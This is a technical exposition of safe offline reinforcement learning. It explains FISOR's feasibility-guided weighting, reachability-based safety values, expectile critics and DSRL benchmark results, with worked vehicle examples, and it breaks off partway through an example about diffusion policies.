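# Feasibility-guided diffusion and weighted behavior cloning for hard-constrained offline control

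## Offline control under a hard safety constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to choose actions that bring more reward, a number given after each action that measures how well things are going. Offline reinforcement learning does this from a fixed log of past behavior, with no further trials in the environment. It appeals to people who run robots, vehicles or industrial plants, where a half-trained controller can break things while it experiments. Safe offline reinforcement learning also requires the finished controller to stay within a safety limit.

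Most methods enforce that limit on average over many runs. A smaller and newer group aims to produce a controller that never breaks it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, FISOR, in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, and wrote that every earlier offline method they knew of enforced the limit only on average. FISOR and related methods estimate from the log which states and actions are safe, then use that estimate to build a controller. Some weight the logged actions by safety before imitating them. Others guide a diffusion model, which generates an action by removing noise from a random vector in several steps. Many also draw several candidate actions and discard those that look unsafe. The safety estimate comes from control theory, with changes that let a neural network learn it from data.

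### A vehicle and a hazard

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small vehicle that must reach a goal without touching either of two round hazards. The vehicle's *state* consists of its two coordinates, speed and heading. An *action* consists of an acceleration and an angular acceleration. The *reward* at each step is the reduction in distance to the goal since the previous step, so driving fast and straight toward the goal gives the highest reward. A controller, or *policy* (π), picks an action for each state, often by drawing from a probability distribution.

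Safety enters through a *violation signal* h, a number attached to each state, positive when the vehicle is breaking the limit and zero or negative otherwise. Here

$$h = R_{\text{hazard}} - \min\{d_1, d_2\},$$

where R is the radius of a hazard and d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the vehicle to the two centers. Two meters outside the nearest edge, h is −2. Half a meter inside it, h is +0.5. (One sentence in the paper's appendix has the sign backwards, but the formula and everything built on it agree with this reading.)

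The *cost*, c = max(h, 0), equals the size of the violation in an unsafe state and zero in every safe state. A state ten meters from danger therefore has the same cost as one ten centimeters away. Many datasets contain only the cost, so the methods have to construct an h from it.

### Why a cost limit of zero works badly

The usual formulation of safe reinforcement learning puts a *soft constraint* on the cost:

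$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le l .$$

Under a soft constraint, the expected total cost must not exceed a chosen limit l. If l is 10, a vehicle that incurs no cost on nine drives and a cost of 100 on the tenth, when it drives through a hazard, averages 10 and satisfies the constraint. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe such limits as bounding violations in aggregate without addressing them at individual states. The limit is also difficult to choose. When Zheng and colleagues varied it for several soft-constraint methods, a smaller limit sometimes led to a higher final cost.

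A *hard constraint* requires h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t. Zheng and colleagues class a cap above zero on the cost of each step as soft too, because it still allows small violations.

In exact arithmetic, setting l to zero and requiring it from every state turns the soft version into the hard one, because a sum of nonnegative numbers is zero only if each of them is zero. This is unreliable with learned *critics*, the neural networks that estimate future reward or future cost. The true cost value of a safe state is exactly zero, the lowest possible value, but a network fitted to noisy data almost never outputs exactly zero. It might output 0.004 at a state far from any hazard, and a literal test of "cost at most zero" would then mark that state as unsafe.

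Zheng and colleagues tried the natural fix, a tolerance of 0.001, on the vehicle problem, but the area that the cost critic marked as unsafe was still large and inaccurate. They also built a variant of FISOR that uses the cost value to decide which states are safe. It earned less reward than the full method on all eight simulated tasks in the comparison and exceeded the cost limit on two of them.

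Critic errors do more harm when costs must stay below a threshold. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a small bias in a reward critic rarely matters much in ordinary offline learning. However, a cost critic that slightly underestimates cost can remove the safety penalty altogether, and one that overestimates it makes the controller too cautious. They saw both failures in the same algorithm, whose controllers incurred high safety costs on some navigation tasks and barely moved on driving tasks.

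A zero limit is also impossible to satisfy in states where no controller can stay safe, and better critics would not fix this.

### The safety value and the feasible region

Suppose the vehicle is traveling at four meters per second along a straight track toward the center of a hazard with a five-meter radius. Its brakes slow it by two meters per second each second, so it needs two seconds and four meters to stop. If the hazard's edge is five meters ahead, full braking stops the vehicle one meter short of it. If the edge is three meters ahead, even full braking leaves the vehicle one meter inside the hazard. In that second state, h is −3, which is well within the constraint, even though a collision is already certain.

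The *safety value* captures this difference. It is the worst violation signal met from a state onward, under the safest behavior available:

$$V_h(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s .$$

The maximum over time gives the constraint value at the worst moment of a trajectory, and the minimum over policies gives the lowest such value that any policy can achieve. In the example, V_h is −1 from five meters away and +1 from three. Q_h(s, a) is the corresponding value when the first action is fixed to a and the safest behavior follows. If the vehicle at five meters coasts for one second before braking, it stops three meters inside the hazard. Q_h for coasting is therefore +3, which makes the action unsafe even though the state is safe, with a V_h of −1.

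A state s is *feasible* if V_h(s) ≤ 0, which means some controller can keep the vehicle safe from there forever. The *feasible region* is the set of all such states. Outside it, every controller eventually violates the limit and can at best keep the violation small.

Because V_h takes both signs, it avoids the problem with the cost value. If the critic outputs −0.7 when the correct value is −1, the state still counts as feasible. Errors change the classification only near the boundary. For the vehicle, Zheng and colleagues could compute the true feasible region by simulating the safest maneuver from each state, which is to brake as hard as possible while turning away from the hazard. Their critic learned from 100,000 logged steps, half from a trained controller and half from a random one, and its region was much closer to the true one than the cost critic's was.

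The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Control theorists call it *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis*, and many of them use the opposite sign, so that positive means safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses that sign convention and describes the problem as a game between the controller and a worst-case disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road. The definition above does not include an adversarial disturbance.

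The classical method computes the value by solving an equation on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With 100 points per coordinate, the four-number vehicle needs 100 million cells, and the grid for a humanoid robot with dozens of joints would be too large to compute. Learning from samples avoids the grid but requires a great many samples, as the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Collecting them is difficult when each failed attempt does damage, but an existing log provides samples without new accidents.

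### Learning the value one step at a time

Reinforcement learning usually builds long-run values out of single steps. For safety the one-step relation is simple. The worst moment from now on is either now or later, so if s' is the state that follows s under the safest action,

$$V_h(s) = \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}.$$

This can fail when used directly as a training rule. Suppose the network starts with a value of 100 for every state. The maximum of h(s) and 100 is 100 everywhere, so the rule changes nothing and training settles on an answer that is wrong at every state. The update is not a *contraction*, which means that repeating it need not shrink the gap between a wrong guess and the right one.

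Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, supplied the repair that the offline methods still use. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, mixes in the violation signal of the present state:

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}.$$

Each pass now multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, less than a hundredth of the initial error remains after 500 passes, and the false solution of 100 everywhere disappears. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current h counts.

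Discounting introduces an error, as the braking example shows. From three meters away, the vehicle passes through signals of −3, 0 and +1, so the true value is +1. The discounted rule gives 0.95 when γ is 0.99 and 0.51 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.7, it gives −0.41, which wrongly classifies the state as feasible even though a violation is unavoidable. Discounting can only make a state look safer than it is, because the current h is never worse than the worst h from the present onward. Too strong a discount therefore makes the feasible region too large.

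*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the discount as inserted ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes some discounted versions for changing the original meaning of reachability. It also proposes a contractive operator that still places the region's boundary correctly.

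Chen and colleagues describe the tension as coupling, because the same parameter γ must be close to 1 for accuracy but below 1 for stable training. Their alternative looks ahead a random number of steps, takes the worst signal along the way, and only sometimes uses the network's own estimate at the end, so two separate settings control accuracy and stability. However, it evaluates an existing policy, while the offline methods must also find the safest one. FISOR and the 2026 method of Keswani and colleagues both keep the one-step rule with γ near 1.

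### Staying near the logged actions

To find the safest behavior, the rule must set V_h(s') to the minimum of Q_h(s', a') over all next actions a'. Taking that minimum is dangerous when Q_h is learned from a log.

Suppose the logged drivers never swerved hard at full speed. The critic still estimates a value for that action by extrapolating from others, and the estimate may be far off. Taking a minimum over all actions favors those whose values the critic underestimates, so the reckless swerve can look like the safest option. Its false value then enters the training target for the preceding state, and the error spreads backward through the value estimates. Reward estimates have the same problem, except that taking a maximum favors values that are too high. An online learner would try the swerve, crash and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't collect the data it needs to do so.

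Offline methods therefore keep the new controller close to the *behavior policy*, the unknown mixture of controllers that produced the log. Many add a limit on how far the two may diverge. The controller must then earn high reward, stay safe and stay close to the data at once, and these goals often conflict.

Critics can avoid unseen actions more directly. *Implicit Q-learning*, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced for reward alone, never asks the critic about an action that the log does not contain. It replaces the maximum over actions by an *expectile*, a kind of lopsided average. For logged pairs (s, a), it fits the state value V_r(s) to the action values Q_r(s, a) by minimizing

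$$|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s),$$

where **1**(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this is ordinary least squares, and V_r is the average value of the logged actions. With τ = 0.9, an action that is better than V_r pulls nine times as hard, for the same gap, as one that is worse. As τ approaches 1, V_r approaches the value of the best action in the log.

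How quickly the expectile approaches the maximum as τ rises depends on how common the good action is. Suppose a state has ten logged actions, nine with value 0 and one with value 10. The average is 1, and the expectile is 5 at τ = 0.9 and about 9.2 at τ = 0.99. A higher τ brings the expectile closer to the maximum but makes the fit harder, so Kostrikov and colleagues tune τ, using 0.7 for locomotion tasks and 0.9 for mazes.

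Q_r is trained with a separate loss, the squared difference between Q_r(s, a) and r + γV_r(s'). This loss averages over the random outcomes of an action, so the asymmetric expectile loss applies only to the choice of action. If an expectile were also taken over outcomes, a poor action that sometimes leads to a good state by chance would be overvalued.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed the benefit of this on a small maze, with a log of one optimal run and 99 random ones. When they learned the value of the logged behavior, the estimates fell to roughly zero a short way from the goal. Implicit Q-learning recovered values close to the true ones because it could propagate value back from the goal, step by step, through the few actions that led there.

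The last stage of the method turns critics into a controller by *weighted behavior cloning*. It imitates the logged actions, weighting each by exp(βA_r), where β sets how strongly the weights favor good actions. The *reward advantage* A_r = Q_r − V_r is how much more future reward an action should bring than the value of its state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same three parts, and concludes from them that offline learning can improve on its data without maximizing over actions that the data do not support.

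For safety, low values are good, so Zheng and colleagues turned the loss around:

$$|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u>0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

Now the actions with a *lower* violation get more weight, and V_h approaches the value of the safest logged action. Q_h learns from the discounted update above, with this V_h in place of the minimum. Both Zheng and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues train two copies each of Q_h and Q_r, and use the larger Q_h value and the smaller Q_r value.

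The lopsided average errs on the cautious side here. If the safe logged actions in a state have a Q_h of −1 and the rest have +1, then at τ = 0.9 the fitted V_h falls below zero only when more than one action in ten is safe. When safe actions are rarer than that, the method classifies the state as infeasible, even though the log contains a safe action. Zheng and colleagues found in their vehicle experiments that a smaller τ shrank the learned region, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

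Randomness, by contrast, can make Q_h too lenient, because training with a plain squared loss makes it average over what might happen next. An action that leads to a value of −1 nine times in ten and to +1 the tenth time gets a Q_h of about −0.8, which passes as safe. The average is the right thing to learn for reward, but not for a constraint that allows no violations. The same action would count as unsafe in the control theorists' game against the worst disturbance. The zero threshold is therefore trustworthy only where the state and action nearly determine what follows and the critic has seen enough data to be accurate.

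### The DSRL benchmark

Nearly all the methods report results on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It has 38 simulated tasks in three families:

- *SafetyGymnasium* has 21 tasks. In 16 of them a point robot or a car must reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles under safety limits. In the other five a simulated animal or walker must run without exceeding a speed limit.
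- *BulletSafetyGym* has eight, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs or circles. Episodes are shorter.
- *MetaDrive* has nine driving tasks, with roads and traffic of varying difficulty.

Liu and colleagues generated the logs by training controllers with several online safe-learning algorithms at many cost limits and recording their runs. After they thinned out near-duplicates, over 75,000 trajectories remained, some safe and some not. The hard tasks are those where the runs with the highest reward also have a high cost, because a learner that imitates high-reward runs may copy their unsafe behavior. The collection is still used, for example in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which took its test tasks from it.

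DSRL gives each controller two scores. *Normalized return* rescales the total reward of an episode by the lowest and highest returns in the data for that task:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} .$$

A controller at 1 matches the best logged run. One that does worse than the worst run scores below zero. *Normalized cost* divides the average total cost of an episode, C_π, by the cost limit:

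$$C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{l + \epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. By the benchmark's convention, a controller with a normalized cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

That criterion is soft because a score of 1 or less means only that the average cost stayed within the limit, even if some steps were unsafe. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the limit is 10, a controller can spend ten steps of every episode inside a hazard and still count as safe. Only a cost of exactly zero in every episode would show that a controller had satisfied the hard constraint during the test.

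The cost limit also differs between papers. Liu and colleagues average each score over three limits. *FAWAC* (2024), which presents a weighted-regression method, uses limits of 10, 20 and 40. Zheng and colleagues use 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other two families, to mimic safety-critical applications. A controller with an average cost of 9 scores 0.9 against a limit of 10, 1.8 against a limit of 5, and about 0.2 against a limit of 40.

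## FISOR's rule for weighting logged actions by feasibility

After training the reward and safety critics, FISOR fits a controller to imitate the logged actions, using the critics to weight each action. In a feasible state, actions with a positive Q_h get zero weight, and the others get more weight the higher their reward advantage. In an infeasible state, the weight depends only on safety.

### An objective with two cases

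Because no controller can satisfy the hard constraint from an infeasible state, Zheng and colleagues pose a different problem on each side of the boundary. Let V_h^π(s) be the worst violation signal from s onward under one particular policy π, so that V_h(s) is the lowest V_h^π(s) that any policy can reach. Let V_r^π(s) be the expected future reward under π. In feasible states the problem is

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_s\big[V_r^\pi(s)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_h^\pi(s) \le 0, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) \le \epsilon,$$

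and in infeasible states it is

$$\min_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_s\big[V_h^\pi(s)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) \le \epsilon .$$

Here π_β is the behavior policy. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* D_KL(π‖π_β) is the average of log(π/π_β) over the actions that π picks. It is zero when the two policies are identical and infinite when π sometimes picks actions that π_β never takes, so a finite bound ε keeps the controller to the kinds of actions found in the log.

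The objective closely resembles that of RCRL, an online method from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). RCRL represents the feasible region by a safety value and uses that value as the constraint while it trains the policy. It trains the policy and safety value together with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight on constraint violations. The paper proves convergence to a local optimum, but Zheng and colleagues consider the joint training unstable because an error in any of the three affects the others.

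To test this, they adapted RCRL to offline data by adding an imitation term and tuning it. On the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, RCRL averaged a normalized return of −0.08 and a normalized cost of 17.13, compared with 0.39 and 0.10 for FISOR. On the nine MetaDrive tasks, its cost was nearly as low as FISOR's (0.27 against 0.25), but its return was −0.05 against 0.36, which means that on average it earned less than the lowest-return logged run. Because the inventors of a competing method made this adaptation, the results are weak evidence of how well RCRL could work offline if others adapted it.

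FISOR avoids the joint training by replacing everything that depends on π with quantities that the critics have already fixed. One is the reward advantage A_r. The other is the safety advantage A_h = Q_h − V_h, which measures how much worse the worst moment becomes when the controller takes action a first instead of the safest action. The problem in a feasible state becomes

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(a|s) = 0 \ \text{ wherever } Q_h(s,a) > 0,$$

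and in an infeasible state it becomes

$$\min_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_h(s,a)\big],$$

with the same bound on the divergence in both. Training now consists of three separate jobs: fit the safety critics, fit the reward critics, and imitate with weights. The policy never feeds back into the critics. Zheng and colleagues report about 45 minutes for a million training steps on a single graphics card.

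The substitution is less sound for reward than for safety. FISOR's proof that a higher A_r leads to a higher return leaves out the safety constraint, and A_r is defined as if later actions were free of that constraint. EpiFlow, a later method, addresses this weakness.

### From the objective to the weights

Take one feasible state and keep only the actions with Q_h ≤ 0. The best distribution over them maximizes

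$$L = \sum_a \pi(a)A_r(a) \;-\; \mu\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - \epsilon\Big) \;-\; \lambda\Big(\sum_a \pi(a) - 1\Big),$$

where μ > 0 is the price of diverging from the log and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

$$A_r(a) - \mu\log\pi(a) + \mu\log\pi_\beta(a) - \mu - \lambda = 0 .$$

Solving for π(a) gives π_β(a)·exp(A_r(a)/μ) times a factor that is the same for every action. In an infeasible state, the same steps with −A_h in place of A_r, and with every action allowed, give π_β(a)·exp(−A_h(a)/μ). Writing α₁ and α₂ for the values of 1/μ in the two cases, the result is

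$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\,w(s,a), \qquad w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)}\cdot \mathbf{1}\big(Q_h(s,a)\le 0\big) & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0,\\[4pt] e^{-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s)>0. \end{cases}$$

Zheng and colleagues print the derivative with the signs of the two logarithms reversed in both the January 2024 preprint and the conference version. As printed, the equation would give exp(−α₁A_r) and favor the actions with the least reward. Their final formula has the correct sign, so the error does not affect the method.

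The logged actions are already samples from π_β, so imitating each one with weight w produces the desired distribution without estimating π_β. FISOR does this by multiplying a diffusion policy's training loss by w.

The *temperatures* α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the weights separate good actions from bad ones. FISOR uses α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 5 everywhere. A fixed bound ε on divergence would instead require a different μ, and hence a different temperature, in each state, and it could leave some states without a solution. If safe actions make up a share p of what the behavior policy does in a state, every policy confined to them has a divergence of at least −ln p. When p is 1%, this minimum is 4.6, so no policy could satisfy both constraints in that state if ε were below 4.6. A fixed temperature gives a solution whenever the log contains at least one safe action, but it lets the controller diverge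 further from the log in some states than in others.

FISOR also caps the weights at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones, so a few extreme actions can't dominate training. At these temperatures, an action reaches the cap when its A_r is about 1.5 or its A_h is about −1.

### Four actions in one state

Suppose the vehicle is in a feasible state where the log contains four equally common actions. With α₁ = 3, the weights are as follows.

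| Action | A_r | Q_h | Weight | Share of the policy | Share if the critic wrongly passes the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 58% |
| Coast | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.82 | 56% | 24% |
| Brake gently | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 31% | 13% |
| Brake hard | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.41 | 13% | 5% |

Among the actions that pass the feasibility test, the safety margin does not affect the weight. Coasting gets the largest share of the weight because it brings the most reward, even though it comes closest to a violation. The controller therefore tends to operate near the boundary of the feasible region whenever the reward is higher there.

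The last column shows the effect of a critic error. If the critic underestimates the Q_h of accelerating by 0.3, accelerating passes the test and goes from being excluded to being the most likely action. Such errors matter most for actions that are both rewarding and dangerous, because a high A_r multiplies their weight once they pass.

If the vehicle is closer to the hazard, in an infeasible state with V_h = 0.5, the same four actions might have Q_h values of 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Their safety advantages are then 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. With α₂ = 5, the policy gives accelerating a probability of about 2%, coasting 8%, gentle braking 34% and hard braking 56%. Reward no longer affects the weights. Accelerating keeps a small probability because an exponential never reaches zero. A rule that excluded every action with a positive Q_h would exclude all four and leave the controller no action to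 choose.

### Why excluding unsafe actions keeps the system safe

The zero weights limit only the next action, while the hard constraint covers every future state. Zheng and colleagues connect the two by induction.

Suppose that transitions are deterministic, so that taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state s'. By the definition of the safety value,

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}.$$

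Suppose the vehicle starts in a feasible state s₀ and its policy never takes an action with a positive Q_h. Its first action a₀ then satisfies Q_h(s₀, a₀) ≤ 0. Because Q_h(s₀, a₀) is the larger of h(s₀) and V_h(s₁), both are at most zero, so the vehicle is safe now and its next state is feasible. V_h(s₁) is the lowest Q_h available in s₁, so at least one action there has Q_h ≤ 0. The same argument applies to each later state, so h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step.

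The proof assumes an exact safety critic. If the critic estimates a negative Q_h for an action whose true Q_h is positive, that single action can take the vehicle out of the feasible region, after which the proof no longer applies.

It also assumes that the policy puts exactly zero probability on excluded actions. A network trained on weighted examples only approximates this. If the controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking an unsafe action at each step, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one in 1,000 steps.

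Deterministic transitions matter because, when transitions are random, the induction holds only if every possible next state is feasible. The trained Q_h only averages over those states. Zheng and colleagues list disturbances and probabilistic constraints among the situations FISOR may handle poorly.

FISOR applies the rule only at logged states, but the finished controller may reach others, where neither the critics nor the policy had any training data. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason why FISOR does not reach zero violations everywhere; it still recorded some violations on 19 of the 26 benchmark tasks they used. Their other reason is that the critics are only approximately optimal even within the data. They note that the proof carries over to the offline setting only if the log contains every state the controller visits, and not too much less often, and that enforcing this is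 a longstanding problem in offline learning.

They also trained FISOR and several competitors on half and a tenth of the data. With a tenth, all of those competitors failed, while FISOR became slightly less safe but stayed within the cost limit. This result is encouraging for small logs, although a random tenth of a varied log can still cover most of the same situations. A log with almost no violations poses a different problem, because it gives the safety critic few positive examples. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses that case, starting from the same safety value and the same kind of one-step update as FISOR.

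### A safety signal made from a cost

The DSRL benchmark logs only a cost, so Zheng and colleagues set the violation signal h to −1 when the cost is zero and to M = 25 when it is positive. They chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted V_h was near zero, a condition they could check without running the controller.

This choice, together with the discount factor γ = 0.99, determines what the critic classifies as safe. The numbers in the rest of this discussion are calculated from the update rule; Zheng and colleagues do not report them.

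Consider a state from which a violation is unavoidable in exactly k steps. At the violation itself the value is 25. Each step before it, the update adds 1% of the current signal, −1, to 99% of the next state's value, so

$$V_k = -0.01 + 0.99\,V_{k-1}, \qquad V_0 = 25,$$

which gives

$$V_k = -1 + 26\cdot 0.99^{\,k}.$$

The value is 22.5 at k = 10 and 8.5 at k = 100. It crosses zero when 0.99^k = 1/26, at k ≈ 324.2, so a state is classified as feasible if its unavoidable violation is more than 324 steps away.

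This breaks the induction even with a perfectly trained critic. At 325 steps from the violation, the state's value is −0.008, so the rule treats it as feasible. One step later the value is +0.002 and the state counts as infeasible, although the controller took only actions that the rule allows. The error hardly matters for a car that can stop within a few dozen steps, because a violation becomes unavoidable only when it is that close, well within the 324 steps where the value is positive. It would matter in a slow process, such as a tank that fills over thousands of steps and can't be drained.

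Chance produces a second kind of error. Suppose an action taken in a safe state leads to a violation at the next step with probability p, and otherwise to a state with the best possible value, −1. The squared loss makes Q_h converge to the average target:

$$Q_h = -0.01 + 0.99\,\big[25p - (1-p)\big] = -1 + 25.74\,p .$$

This is at or below zero when p is at most 1/25.74, so an action with up to about a 3.9% chance of violation at the next step counts as safe.

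The risk can then build up over repeated actions, because Q_h is defined with the safest behavior after the first action and so includes the risk of taking that action only once. If a maneuver with a 3% risk is available at every step and brings extra reward, its Q_h is −0.23 each time, so it counts as feasible and receives a higher weight than the safer alternatives. A controller that takes it at 100 steps in a row has about a 95% chance of at least one violation. Like FISOR, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* averages over next states in its discounted equation for random dynamics, though it also includes a worst-case disturbance.

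A larger M would make both tests stricter. With M = 100, an action would pass only if its chance of violation were below 1%, and the critic would detect unavoidable violations up to 459 steps ahead. However, M also affects the expectile used to approximate the value of the safest logged action. With Q_h values of −1 and +1, just over one safe action in ten was enough to make a state feasible at τ = 0.9. With M = 25, an action that leads straight into a violation has a Q_h of 24.74, and a few such actions raise the expectile sharply. The fitted V_h then falls below zero only when more than about 73% of the logged actions are safe.

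Suppose half of the logged actions near a hazard are safe and the other half cause a violation at the next step. The fitted V_h is about +1.6, so FISOR treats the state as infeasible despite the safe actions. The formula for infeasible states then gives each safe action the maximum weight of 150 and each unsafe action a weight of nearly zero. The controller still learns to avoid the hazard, but it imitates all the safe actions equally, regardless of reward. On the benchmark, this formula therefore applies to much ordinary hazard avoidance as well as to emergencies.

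The rule does less once the vehicle is in an unsafe state. There, h is 25 and no later value can exceed it, so every action has a Q_h of 25. All safety advantages are then zero, and the rule reduces to plain imitation, with no preference for actions that leave the hazard sooner. Just before an unavoidable violation, only discounting separates the actions, by giving a slightly lower Q_h to those that postpone the violation. The two-level signal contains no information about how severe a violation is. With a graded signal such as the vehicle's distance from the hazard, the rule can also prefer a shallow violation to a deep one, and Zheng and colleagues show the vehicle first escaping from infeasible states and then continuing to its goal.

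*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an online method, also treats feasible and infeasible states separately, but in infeasible states it minimizes the discounted sum of future costs. This sum reflects both how often violations occur and how large they are, so a quick exit from a hazard scores better than a slow one. Under certain assumptions, the method also guarantees a return to the feasible region whenever some controller can achieve it. Zheng and colleagues also start from a cumulative cost in infeasible states, but they replace it with the safety value, so FISOR uses one pair of safety critics for both feasible and infeasible states.

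### Ablations

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Zheng and colleagues report these scores on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks for the ablated variant that determines feasibility from a cost value.

| Task | Return with cost value | Return with safety value | Normalized cost with cost value | Normalized cost with safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
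| AntRun | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| BallRun | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| DroneRun | −0.11 | 0.30 | 5.12 | 0.55 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | −0.21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The average return falls from 0.39 to −0.03, and the average normalized cost rises from 0.10 to 1.12. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lost reward to excessive caution, because errors in the cost critic make too many states look infeasible and the controller stops pursuing reward in those states. That fits CarRun, where the variant had no violations but earned less reward than the worst logged run. It does not explain DroneRun, where the variant earned less and its cost was five times the limit. Excessive caution alone would not cause violations, so the cost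 critic probably misjudges which actions are safe as well as which states are.

The second ablation sets the weight to zero in every infeasible state. On the six SafetyGymnasium car tasks, the average normalized cost rises from 0.53 with the full method to 4.09. It rises from 0.26 to 4.61 in one of the two button-pressing tasks, and from 0.33 to 5.46 in the harder of the two goal-reaching tasks. Only the easier pushing task stays within the limit, with an increase from 0.28 to 0.86.

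Zheng and colleagues conclude that the controller needs to learn recovery behavior. The result shows that the controller needs training in infeasible states, but a weight of zero removes all training there, so the policy network has to extrapolate from examples in feasible states. This extrapolation alone may cause some of the extra cost. A variant that imitated all logged actions equally in infeasible states would show how much the weights themselves contribute. The calculation about mixed logs suggests another reason for the large effect. If many states near hazards count as infeasible only because the expectile is cautious, the ablation deletes the examples that would have taught the controller to steer around those hazards.

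The third test varied the expectile setting τ on the easier pushing task. A larger τ made the controller more aggressive and a smaller one made it more conservative, but τ had little effect on whether the controller stayed within the cost limit. The change in behavior is consistent with the update rule. For a state with the two-level signal to count as feasible, about 96% of its logged actions must be safe at τ = 0.5, 73% at 0.9, and 20% at 0.99. A larger τ therefore lets the controller pursue reward in more states. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9 for all 26 tasks and present this as evidence that FISOR needs little tuning. The benchmark results support that, since the same settings kept the average cost within the limit on every task. However, one pushing task is a narrow basis for the claim that τ barely affects safety.

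### Imitation without reward labels

The rule also works when the log records costs but no rewards. Without rewards there is no A_r, so the weight in a feasible state is just the indicator, which is 1 if Q_h ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. In the example with four actions, coasting and the two kinds of braking would each get a third of the policy's probability. The formula for infeasible states stays the same.

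Zheng and colleagues tested this on three MetaDrive driving tasks of medium difficulty. From each log they kept the safe and unsafe runs with a total reward above 220 and removed the reward labels. The learner had to copy the skilled driving without copying the parts that broke the safety limit. They compared FISOR with plain imitation and with two versions that add a penalty for predicted cost, one with a fixed strength and one that adjusts it toward a cost limit of 10. FISOR did better than all three, reproducing the expert driving while avoiding unsafe outcomes.

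These experiments use M = 1 instead of 25. By the same calculations as before, an action now passes with up to about a 50% chance of a violation at the next step, and a state counts as feasible even when a violation at least 69 steps away is unavoidable. A state also counts as feasible once about 10% of its logged actions are safe, compared with 73% before. The critic therefore excludes far fewer states for having both safe and unsafe logged actions, but it is reliable only where the outcome of an action is close to certain.

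## FISOR's diffusion policy and why the weights go into training

FISOR needs a network to represent its target distribution, which is proportional to π_β(a|s)·w(s,a). The most common choice in reinforcement learning, a single Gaussian, can peak at an action with zero weight. FISOR instead uses a diffusion model and multiplies the model's training loss by w(s,a).

### Two safe actions with an unsafe one between them

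Suppose the vehicle is heading straight at a hazard but is still far enough away to pass it on either side. Let −1 stand for steering hard left and +1 for hard right, and suppose anything between −0.5 and 0.5 ends in a collision. The logged drivers went left, straight and right equally often. Going straight has a positive Q_h, so it gets zero weight. Left and right bring the same reward, so their weights are equal.

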